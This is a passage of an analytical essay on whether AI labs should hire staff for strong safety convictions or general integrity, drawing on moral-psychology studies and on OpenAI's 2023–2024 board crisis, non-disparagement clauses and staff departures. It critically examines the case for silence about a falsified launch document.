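A lab hiring for strong safety convictions could easily ask about them, but the standard questions have obvious right answers. Any applicant asked how far AI safety is connected to their core moral beliefs can see that they should say "very much." Sincere applicants may also overestimate what they would do, as Hornsey's students seem to have done.

Suppose 30 percent of applicants have strong safety convictions. All of them say so in the interview, and so do 80 percent of the others, because they want the job. Then only 35 percent of the applicants who profess conviction have it, so hiring from that group is barely better than choosing applicants at random.

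As with honesty, past sacrifices are more informative. Suppose 10 percent of convinced applicants have given up something valuable for AI safety, such as a much better-paid job, and only 1 percent of the others have made a similar sacrifice for some other reason. An applicant who had made such a sacrifice would have an 81 percent chance of being convinced, but fewer than four applicants in 100 would have made one. Among the rest, 28 percent would still be convinced, compared with 30 percent of all applicants, so the lack of a sacrifice is almost no evidence against conviction.

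An essay about AI risk is better evidence of conviction if it was written when the subject could hurt an academic career than if it was posted a month before the application. Someone may also be devoted to the lab's success and describe this as concern for safety, so interviewers should ask when they would want the lab to delay a launch even if a rival went ahead.

A practical exercise could test both knowledge and resistance to pressure. The lab might give applicants a launch document with a gap in the testing and see who finds it. Interviewers could then insist that the gap is harmless and see who changes their mind without a good reason. Like an integrity test, this would work better for screening out the weakest applicants than for ranking the rest.

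An anonymous survey of staff, run by an outside body, would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate conviction. Repeating the survey could show whether conviction fades as employees' equity grows, though the lab couldn't use it to choose between applicants.

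## When does conviction lead people to excuse wrongdoing?

A lab that hired only people with strong convictions about AI safety could still publish a false launch document, because the people most worried about AI might decide that launching the model serves their cause. According to Skitka and colleagues, when people's moral convictions are at stake, they tend to think that duties come from the purpose behind a rule rather than from the rule itself. An engineer who thinks this way may defy a manager for the sake of safety, but she may also decide that safety matters more than describing the testing accurately.

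### Fair procedure and the right result

In 2000 Americans argued over Elián González, a young Cuban boy whose mother had drowned while bringing him to Florida. Relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, and his father wanted him back in Cuba. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed a random national sample about the case, which ended with the boy returning to his father. Summarising this and related research in *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) report that people with a strong moral stake in a result judge fairness more by whether they get that result than by whether the procedure was fair.

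The psychologists Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler disputed the claim that conviction overrides concern for procedure. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their analysis in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, replying that people's opinion of the procedure before a decision had little or no effect on the judgements in dispute. However, they accepted that this opinion sometimes predicted how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards, even among people with a moral stake in the result.

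Two other studies suggest limits to the effect. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, found that people judging a trial cared about fair procedure when the defendant's guilt was unclear. Skitka (2002) found that people with strong moral positions on abortion, civil rights or immigration considered political institutions as fair as other people did, unless the institutions seemed to threaten those positions. Together, the studies suggest that people with strong convictions disregard procedure when they are sure of the right answer and the procedure might give the wrong one. An engineer who is unsure whether the new model is dangerous should still want proper tests, but one who is certain that her lab must beat its rivals may see the tests as an obstacle.

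*Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, a summary from the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes a survey by Allison Mueller and Linda Skitka. Participants read a political monologue about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive care. The researchers told them, at random, that it was true or false, and asked whether the speaker had been justified in delivering it. Participants were more accepting of a lie when it served a moral goal they shared. They judged a speaker who argued for the other side more harshly, whether they had been told the monologue was true or false.

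All the respondents valued honesty, so a questionnaire about honesty might not have identified the people who would excuse the lie. But someone could tolerate a stranger's lie, which has no consequences for them, without being willing to lie at work. A lab could check whether the pattern holds among its own staff by showing them the same false claim about testing, attributed at random to their own company or to a rival. If convinced staff forgave their own company more readily than other staff did, that would be a warning sign.

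### The pen experiment

Mullen and Nadler tested whether a ruling that offends people's convictions makes them behave worse in an unrelated matter. A week before the experiment, students answered questions about their view on abortion and how much they saw it as a moral one. They then read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion. The researchers varied both the verdict and the fairness of the procedure. In the unfair trial, the jury was stacked against the doctor and the judge blocked the defence's closing statement. At the end, the students had to return their borrowed pens, which the researchers had numbered in invisible ink so they could tell who kept one.

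The researchers excluded students who opposed abortion on moral grounds because there were too few of them, and two more exclusions left 115 students. Those with a strong pro-choice conviction were much more willing to accept an acquittal than a guilty verdict. On a scale from -3 to +3, they averaged 2.07 for an acquittal and -0.58 for a guilty verdict, compared with 0.74 and 0.21 for other students. Students noticed when the trial was unfair, but the unfairness had no significant effect on how fair they thought the verdict was or on whether they took a pen.

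| Verdict | Pro-choice conviction: kept the pen | Other students: kept the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Not guilty | 0 of 28 (0%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |

After a guilty verdict, the convinced students were about seven times as likely as the others to keep the pen, but this result depends on four pens. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance is 3.8 percent by Mullen and Nadler's test and about 7 percent by an exact test, which suits such small numbers better. The difference between convinced students who read a guilty verdict and those who read an acquittal is a little more secure, with about a 2 percent probability of arising by chance. The acquittal results also count against the idea that convinced people are generally less honest, since none of those 28 students kept a pen.

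In a second experiment, 106 adults wrote about someone else's immoral act, a time when they had been frustrated, or an ordinary Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private, and reporting tails gave them a chance to earn up to $2 more. Tails was reported by 76 percent of those who had written about an immoral act, 63 percent of the frustrated group and 60 percent of the Tuesday group. Only the first figure differed clearly from the 50 percent expected from honest reports. But Mullen and Nadler compared each group with 50 percent, not with the other groups. If the first group is compared with the other two combined, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

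Nobody appears to have repeated the pen experiment exactly. In a related test, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, found that people who saw someone break one norm became more likely to break others, especially similar ones. This makes some spillover more believable, but it doesn't show that conviction matters. Psychologists had also reported that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, as if they had earned the right to be selfish. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* failed to find this in samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. So there is little reason to expect lab staff to lie because working on safety makes them feel virtuous.

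The experiment is about disillusionment more than about excusing a wrong for a cause, because stealing a pen does not advance abortion rights. At a lab, the closest parallel is an engineer who watches a half-tested model launch over her objections and afterwards stops caring about the company's rules. She might pad her expenses or take confidential files unrelated to the launch.

### Wrongdoing on the employer's behalf

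In 2011 Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham gave the name "unethical pro-organisational behaviour" to misconduct meant to help the employer, which most research on workplace misconduct leaves out. They define it as behaviour that is intended to help the organisation or its members but violates society's values, laws or standards of proper conduct (quoted in McHugh, Duane and Aamodt, *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*). Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they would misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good, or conceal damaging information from the public. An engineer who approves a false document out of loyalty fits this definition well.

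People who identify with their employer are somewhat more willing to do these things. They treat the organisation as part of themselves, for example by feeling its successes as their own or taking criticism of it as a personal insult. McHugh and colleagues list three earlier studies in which identification predicted willingness, with coefficients of .13, .19 and .28. If these are standardised in the usual way, someone one standard deviation higher in identification would score about an eighth to a quarter of a standard deviation higher in willingness. That is a small to moderate difference, and the studies measured what people said they would do.

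Employees also tend to commit more unethical acts for their organisation when their managers behave unethically. Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, pooled 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 participants and found a correlation of about .275 between the two. Their category of unethical leadership includes bending rules for the company, bullying staff and making excuses for misconduct. If half of employees scored high on unethical acts for the organisation, about 64 percent of those with the worse managers would do so, compared with 36 percent of those with the better ones.

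The results varied far more than chance would explain. Harun and Taib removed one strongly negative result as an outlier, which raised the average. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results have gone unpublished, although a second check found no missing studies. The true average could therefore be lower than .275. Many of the studies were surveys, so they can't rule out that employees who already bend the rules describe their managers as doing the same.

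A safety mission could strengthen the link between identifying with an organisation and wrongdoing. Harun and Taib suggest that employees who align themselves with their organisation's mission may come to see unethical acts as necessary to its success. Someone who hides a fault at a carmaker has to put the company ahead of the public, but someone who hides one at an AI lab with a safety mission can tell herself that she is serving both, which probably makes the act easier to live with.

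The mission also gives staff a reason to condemn the company for making a false safety claim, since the claim breaks the promise that drew some of them there. The risk that employees will excuse wrongdoing is greatest when they can no longer tell the cause from the lab. Researchers could look for this by surveying staff on whether they would be pleased if a rival with better safety practices overtook their lab. Nobody has tested whether people who would resent that are more willing to cover for their employer.

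### The argument for staying silent

A convinced employee who wants to excuse the false document can give an argument for it:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not my lab does.
2. My lab is more careful than its rivals.
3. So the world is safer if my lab stays ahead.
4. Objecting to this deception would set my lab back.
5. So I should keep quiet about it.

People usually leave the fourth step unstated, although the argument depends heavily on it. The first three resemble the case for founding Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI and in 2021 started a competing company that they said would put safety first. People have argued about that decision ever since.

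Acting on the claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway can help make the claim true. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, earlier co-led the OpenAI team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to gain a lead. Critics reply that this strategy helped start the race it was meant to win. Hao reports that Google's leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed them. Defenders think someone else would soon have taken the same path. The claim that somebody will build it anyway is more plausible now that several rich companies are competing, since one company's withdrawal would change less. But even if powerful AI is inevitable, people can still influence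 when it arrives and how much care they take with it.

Employees at every lab can believe that theirs is the most careful, but at most one group can be right. Critics of Anthropic say that it has moved from cautious research to selling models to Amazon and the military. Its defenders answer that leaders sometimes change their plans for good reasons, and that Anthropic should be compared with other labs rather than with a perfect company. The engineer also knows that her lab is about to claim more testing than it did. That one false passage gives her less reason to trust the lab's other safety claims, even though it doesn't prove that the rivals are better. Those other claims are probably a large part of why she thinks the lab is careful.

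A careful lab's success could also fail to make the world safer. Anthropic's supporters hope for a "race to the top", in which a successful lab gets others to copy its safety practices. They also argue that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers. Critics point out that rivals also copy the methods that make models more capable. Four future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size. Critics say the paper drew competitors' attention to scaling. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the company has reduced the risk.

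Suppose the engineer accepts all three claims. Whether silence makes a catastrophe less likely still depends on how much an objection would cost the lab and how much danger the deception hides. Let p be the chance that her lab leads if she stays silent, and d the amount by which objecting lowers that chance. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads. If her own lab leads, let the risk be Q when she has stayed silent and C when she has got the problem corrected. Silence then reduces the overall risk only if

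d × (R − C) > p × (Q − C)

Suppose her lab has a 40 percent chance of leading, and objecting would lower this by two percentage points. Suppose the risk is 15 percent if a rival leads and 10 percent if her lab leads and has corrected the problem. By making a rival more likely to lead, objecting would add 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 percentage points, to the overall risk. Silence is safer only if leaving the problem alone adds less than 0.25 percentage points to the risk at her own lab. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a quarter of a point, and an engineer with millions of dollars in stock has a strong incentive to choose numbers that favour silence.

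The two-point loss may also be far too high. She doesn't have to choose between silence and ruining the lab, because she could start by asking her manager to correct the passage to give the true number of tests and days. That might be embarrassing or delay the launch by a week, but it would rarely decide which company leads the industry.

If the first three steps are right, they give her a good reason to stay at the lab, work hard and protect its trade secrets, and perhaps to object internally before she goes to an outside authority. Some secrecy is even a safety measure, since a lab shouldn't publish instructions for getting its model to help with a biological weapon. Nobody needs those instructions to judge the model. But the false passage leads readers to believe that the model is better tested than it is, and a regulator or customer may rely on that belief.

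Someone who judges actions only by their results could imagine a case where lying is best, perhaps because the rival is reckless and the hidden flaw is trivial, but they could use the same argument to justify the next false document. If staff at several labs accept that argument, neither they nor outsiders will have a reliable way to tell which lab is careful.

### Power for the sake of safety

Many employees with strong safety convictions come from the AI safety community, which Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, describes as "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He means that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs. He doesn't accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody can achieve much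 without some power. But he thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, partly because its members focus on results and feel they must act urgently.

Outsiders can't easily check whether people want power for good reasons, so Ngo thinks it is sensible for them to judge the effect on who holds power and push back. He warns especially against believing that it is your job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who believes this will want to control other people, because they might otherwise spoil the plan. The engineer's argument for silence is an example of this, because she would be deciding for the public that it is better off not knowing about the missing tests.

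Ngo recommends informing the public and preventing power from becoming too concentrated. He also says that as the risks become more obvious, decision-makers' general competence matters more and whether they already worry about AI matters less. This counts somewhat against hiring for conviction, but competent people can still be dishonest, and their competence can make them better at misleading regulators.

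A later reviewer of the essay didn't dispute its factual claims but thought it had little practical use. The reviewer expected AI safety to become politically divisive in the United States as it gets more attention, however cooperatively its advocates behave, unless the electoral system changes. This objection applies to Ngo's hope of avoiding a backlash but not to his warning about the urge to control others. The essay's comparison with other advocacy groups is weaker, because Ngo supports it with reasons but no measurements.

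People often cite the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example of a good cause leading to dishonesty. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was getting rich to give the money away, and his foundation funded AI safety work. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding customers and others of billions of dollars. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with his utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Bankman-Fried denied intending to steal. When a reporter asked soon after the collapse whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he said yes, though he added that this wasn't all of it. He may therefore have excused fraud because of his moral beliefs, or used the cause as cover for it.

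### Excuses that need no conviction

Honest people who don't fear AI also have excuses, and can use them without saying anything they believe is false. An engineer who knows little about biology may defer to the specialists and assume that they would have complained if four days was too short. If her job is to confirm the section on server capacity, she may truthfully approve that section and regard the rest as someone else's responsibility. Or she may not know that some of the tests are missing.

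McHugh and colleagues studied decisions of this kind with 201 people. The researchers describe them as technology professionals, but the listed requirements for taking part were only that they be employed American adults who spoke fluent English and used technology more than once a day. Each person read three stories and judged two decisions in each. In one story, a company cuts short the testing of an AI hiring tool to meet a deadline, then suppresses evidence that the tool is biased. Thirty-five percent of participants supported at least one of the six decisions.

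Support was 18.2 percent higher for decisions whose harm was uncertain, such as cutting the tests short, than for those whose harm was clear, such as suppressing the evidence. Uncertainty may have made the first kind easier to excuse, or people may have thought the second kind worse because it mostly involved cover-ups or selling private data. Either way, the result is a concern for labs, where the danger of a half-tested model is nearly always uncertain and an honest employee can say that nobody has shown it to be unsafe.

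A sense of personal responsibility also predicted people's decisions. The questions used to measure it include whether every employee has a duty to question unethical practices, whatever their role, and a perfectly truthful person can disagree with that.

If the form made each signatory responsible for the whole document, an honest engineer would find it harder to look only at her own section. It would do little to stop a convinced colleague who already knows the tests are missing and has decided the launch matters more.

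## What did OpenAI staff do in the crises of 2023 and 2024?

In November 2023, about 770 OpenAI employees had to decide almost overnight whether to sign a letter threatening to quit. By May 2024, probably several hundred former employees had been made to choose between promising never to criticise OpenAI and risking the loss of stock they had already earned. These events are rough tests of how people behave under pressure, because outsiders know roughly how many people faced each choice as well as who objected.

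### The case against Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled it. The directors were supposed to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

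The details came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against the company. Toner testified that there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) covers the testimony of Sutskever, who wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He sent the memo only to the outside directors because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear.

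Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her and others.

One accusation in the memo resembles the case of the launch document. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had heard this from Murati, had not asked Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said it had not occurred to him to check with the other people named in the memo. Nothing he had learned since had changed his view, he said, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A person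 can object to dishonesty and still be careless with evidence, which is one reason to distinguish honesty from conscientiousness.

Altman rejects the accusations. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him telling the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and he attributed the dispute to misunderstandings. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he did not know what they had said but disagreed. A law firm that OpenAI hired after the crisis concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. The firm also found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

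The directors' stated reason was honesty, but their earlier record points at least as much to conviction about safety. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes the three directors who lost their seats as focused on AGI safety, and one of them, Sutskever, co-led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Someone who thinks a company may build a catastrophic technology has an extra reason to object if its leader misleads the board. D'Angelo was less known for such worries and voted the same way, which is slight evidence that concern about honesty could be enough by itself.

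### Why almost everyone signed

On 20 November 2023, OpenAI staff published a letter accusing the board of undermining the company's mission. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless every director resigned. The letter had more than 500 signatures at first (Fortune, 2023). By that evening, more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed, or about 91 percent, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

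Honest employees could disagree about whether to sign, so these signatures should not be counted as failures of integrity. The signatories complained that the board had given no evidence for its charge, and most of them had presumably never heard of Sutskever's memo. One employee could reasonably think it wrong to put hundreds of jobs at risk over an accusation that nobody would explain, while another could think that staff should not overrule the only people with the power to remove the chief executive.

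Employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report. Wccftech, citing the same report, says that some staff felt pressured to sign the letter and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, since most did not want to work there.

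If so, some people signed a threat they did not mean. Many honest people regard bluffing in a negotiation as different from lying, so this is weak evidence about their characters. But it suggests that signing becomes easy once nearly everyone else has signed. The engineer who has to approve the launch document would be in a similar position if hers were the last signature missing.

Sutskever also signed, three days after he had helped remove Altman, and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal. Murati, whose screenshots had filled much of the memo, signed too. Sutskever later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed and had not been worried about losing his equity. He also thought the board had rushed the process, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

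According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought it definitely was not. Both seem to have cared a great deal about the mission, so the strength of their convictions can't explain their disagreement, which was over whether the mission needed OpenAI. A person who thinks her own lab is indispensable will find it hard to keep up any objection that might destroy it, including an objection to dishonesty.

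Staff known for safety research seem to have been slower to sign. When the letter had 702 names, four of nine current employees who had written a paper together on interpreting language models were missing, including William Saunders and Jan Leike, the other leader of the superalignment team. In a random sample of nine employees, that many would be missing about one time in 200. But people picked out this group after seeing the list, which makes a surprising result easier to find, and close colleagues influence one another. Each of the four also had allies nearby, and in the experiment on attitudes to torture, even one ally helped students resist the majority.

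Some employees who didn't sign the letter still opposed the board. Leike publicly called on the directors to resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, says he also thought they should go, but wouldn't sign because the letter didn't ask for independent replacements. He may have refused because he cared about who would oversee a dangerous technology, or because he doesn't sign things he only partly agrees with.

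We do not know who the other non-signers were or why they did not sign. Goldman cites an estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI worked on AGI safety before the departures of 2024. When 702 people had signed, 68 had not, so even if all 30 safety staff were among the 68, more than half of the non-signers worked on something else. Some may have been on holiday or worried about a visa, and others may have objected on principle without saying so publicly.

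### Silence in return for stock

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 appeal for former staff to say whether they were still bound. Those who signed also promised to keep the agreement secret. Outsiders could easily have taken a former employee's silence as a sign that there was nothing to criticise.

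From 2019 the company backed the clause with a threat to people's vested equity, the stock they had already earned by staying long enough. Anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days could lose it. In at least two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his stock but told him he could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so this could have left him with very valuable stock that he could not sell.

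Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. Time valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep it, but he couldn't have known that when he refused, so his decision should be treated as giving up the whole amount. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

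He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it built AGI, and he told the company he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. He had already urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", which fits the first reason. The second is a complaint about unfair treatment that anyone of integrity could have made. He has also said that he and his wife valued his freedom to speak up in future more than the money, and his conviction about safety probably mattered most here. An honest engineer with no particular fears about AI might have found the clause just as unfair, but she would have had less reason to give up $2 million for a freedom she hardly expected to use.

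Very few people are known to have made the same choice. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates from an incomplete list that over 500 people may have signed. Kokotajlo is the only person it identifies who received the agreement and refused to sign, though a few others either refused or never received one. If 500 signed and ten refused, the refusal rate was 2 percent. Some of the 500 left before 2019 and had no equity to lose. Others later worked in AI safety, so safety conviction was not enough to make people refuse.

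Not everyone who signed did so for the money. In a discussion of the appeal, a signer connected with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that losing the equity had never been a worry. The signer had assumed no court would read the clause as covering fair criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because the signer wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would share confidential information. Another former employee received an email from OpenAI lifting the clause, noticed that the promise of secrecy still applied, and said nothing publicly until the company gave permission.

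Both people were keeping their word, which is part of general integrity. The agreement worked best on people who take promises seriously. A less scrupulous former employee could have signed, kept the stock and talked to journalists anonymously.

The policy ended within a week of becoming public. Vox revealed it on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company released most former employees from these clauses and promised not to cancel any vested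 equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo's refusal helped draw attention to the policy, but the former employees who gave Vox the documents may have done as much to end it. They took a legal risk, and their names and motives are unknown. It is also unknown who, if anyone, objected earlier in the legal or personnel departments, and why. An OpenAI representative told a departing employee who wanted more time that the company was "just doing things by the book". Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month before Vox's report. People don't need a view on AI risk to see a problem with threatening someone's earnings to keep them quiet, so general integrity in the legal and personnel departments might have stopped the practice years earlier.

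Anthropic also had non-disparagement clauses, though with much less money at stake. After a critic wrote in mid-2024 that the company had asked at least some employees to sign secret ones, one of its co-founders replied that it had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements, which companies usually offer to people they dismiss, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this.

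A former employee who left in 2022 replied that nothing about it had been unclear, because the agreement explicitly forbade mentioning its existence. Anthropic then said it was not denying having used such agreements, and released this person from the clause entirely. The former employee did not think the company had acted that badly, and a startup founder in the same discussion pointed out that standard severance templates contain both terms.

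Even so, a company founded to put safety first had used a routine contract term that could silence people who criticised its safety. A strong fear of catastrophe apparently doesn't lead people to check personnel paperwork. The company began removing the term about two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI.

### Leaving in 2024

Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff remained by August 2024, and told Goldman that people were "individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, and it is hard to say how unusual the departures were without a turnover rate for the rest of the company. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

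The best-known departures look less alike when sorted by what people said:

| Person | Stated ground | Known price | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | None at first; later, lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI | Unknown | Resigned in February |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Lost confidence in OpenAI; thought the exit agreement unethical | About $2 million at risk | Resigned in April and refused to sign |
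| Ilya Sutskever | A new project | Unknown; he kept a financial interest | Resigned in May |
| Jan Leike | Too little priority for safety | Unknown | Resigned in May and criticised OpenAI publicly |
| Miles Brundage | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Unknown | Resigned in October |
| Richard Ngo | Found it harder to trust that his work would do good | Unknown | Resigned in November |

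All six had worked on AI risk, and so had the 16 people who stayed, so the table can't show whether conviction makes people leave. It does show that we can learn little from a resignation without an explanation. Sutskever and Leike ran the same team and resigned within days of each other. Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024), while Leike wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities for quite some time. Coding both resignations as safety protests would misrepresent what at least one of them said.

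Saunders's case shows why "unknown" is a useful entry. When someone first asked him online why he had resigned, he answered "no comment". By June he was publicly calling for labs to let their staff speak, and he later told a Senate committee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left more to change how he worked than to protest. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, but he presented this as a view that OpenAI's leaders would not find controversial.

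Leike's public statement was about danger. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A member of the team told reporters that OpenAI had pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power and then often refused requests for a fraction of that. Thompson and Bunderson described this kind of betrayal when they wrote about employers who promise to serve a cause. A person could object out of integrity, because OpenAI had broken its word, or out of safety conviction, because the research wasn't getting done. Leike mentioned only the harm to the research, so his stated ground is safety conviction.

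The people who stayed could also have been acting responsibly. Kokotajlo said that some of them had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. He did not regret joining and thought he had probably done some good, but he wished he had left sooner. He also warned those who remained about groupthink. He thought that the majority and the incentives at a company shape what seems reasonable there, so it is unsurprising that each company concludes humanity would be better off if it won the race.

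### Why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and technical secrets well enough against foreign spies, especially China's. After a serious security incident he shared it with the board, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

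OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was leaking. He says the alleged leak was a document of ideas about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers months earlier after removing anything confidential. OpenAI also faulted him for not being forthcoming during its investigation. It has since said that it did not dismiss him for the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, and that it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

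Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the document and the personnel file. He may have lost his job for reporting a danger to the people responsible for overseeing the company, as he says, or for carelessness with its secrets that was unrelated to his memo, as OpenAI says. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that is annoyed with someone may look harder for a breach and find a real one. OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they dispute its account too.

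He was about to receive his first equity, worth close to $1 million, and says OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers. He refused. Like Kokotajlo, he had long been concerned about AGI and had something to say about it.

### Speaking together

In June 2024, current and former lab staff published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement clauses that bar criticism about risk, set up a way for staff to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and accept open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

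Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and complained that they gave few details about what was wrong. Six of the thirteen were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name, and he explained that he had nothing in particular to warn about. So the signatures are evidence that people wanted protection, but most are not reports of wrongdoing.

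The sharpest objection came from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who also took the risks of AGI seriously. He thought that the request about confidential information would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. Product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would know less about what the company was doing. The signatories had already said that companies could avoid this by providing a proper anonymous channel, which staff should use first. Both sides worried about AI and could have scored the same on a scale of safety conviction, but they disagreed about when a person with strong convictions may break a promise of secrecy.

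In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain and its mission would stay the same. The signatories had less to lose by this time, because they had left the company and it had lifted most of the non-disparagement clauses. Several had also spoken out before. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, for example, had signed the letter of June 2024, so a researcher who counted public acts would count the same few people repeatedly.

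Of the twelve, Todor Markov made the most direct complaint about character. In a statement to the court, he called Altman a person of low integrity and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Altman still says he had not known. Markov's complaint was about honesty, and the alleged lie concerned a contract, not any danger from a model. But Goldman lists him among the AGI safety staff who left in 2024, he had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and he thought the episode also cast doubt on OpenAI's commitment to its mission. We therefore can't know whether he would have gone to court over the same lie at a company whose products posed no such danger. Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its use of copyrighted material, is easier to classify because his complaint had nothing to do with catastrophe.

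## Who objected on grounds other than catastrophic risk?

Like Balaji, quite a few employees have objected to things that had little to do with catastrophe, such as advertising, censored research and military contracts. This suggests that people who don't fear catastrophe are also willing to resist. But it is hard to tell whether these employees acted from general honesty or from a conviction about some other issue, which may be just as specific as a fear of AI.

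### Two departures from Google's ethics team

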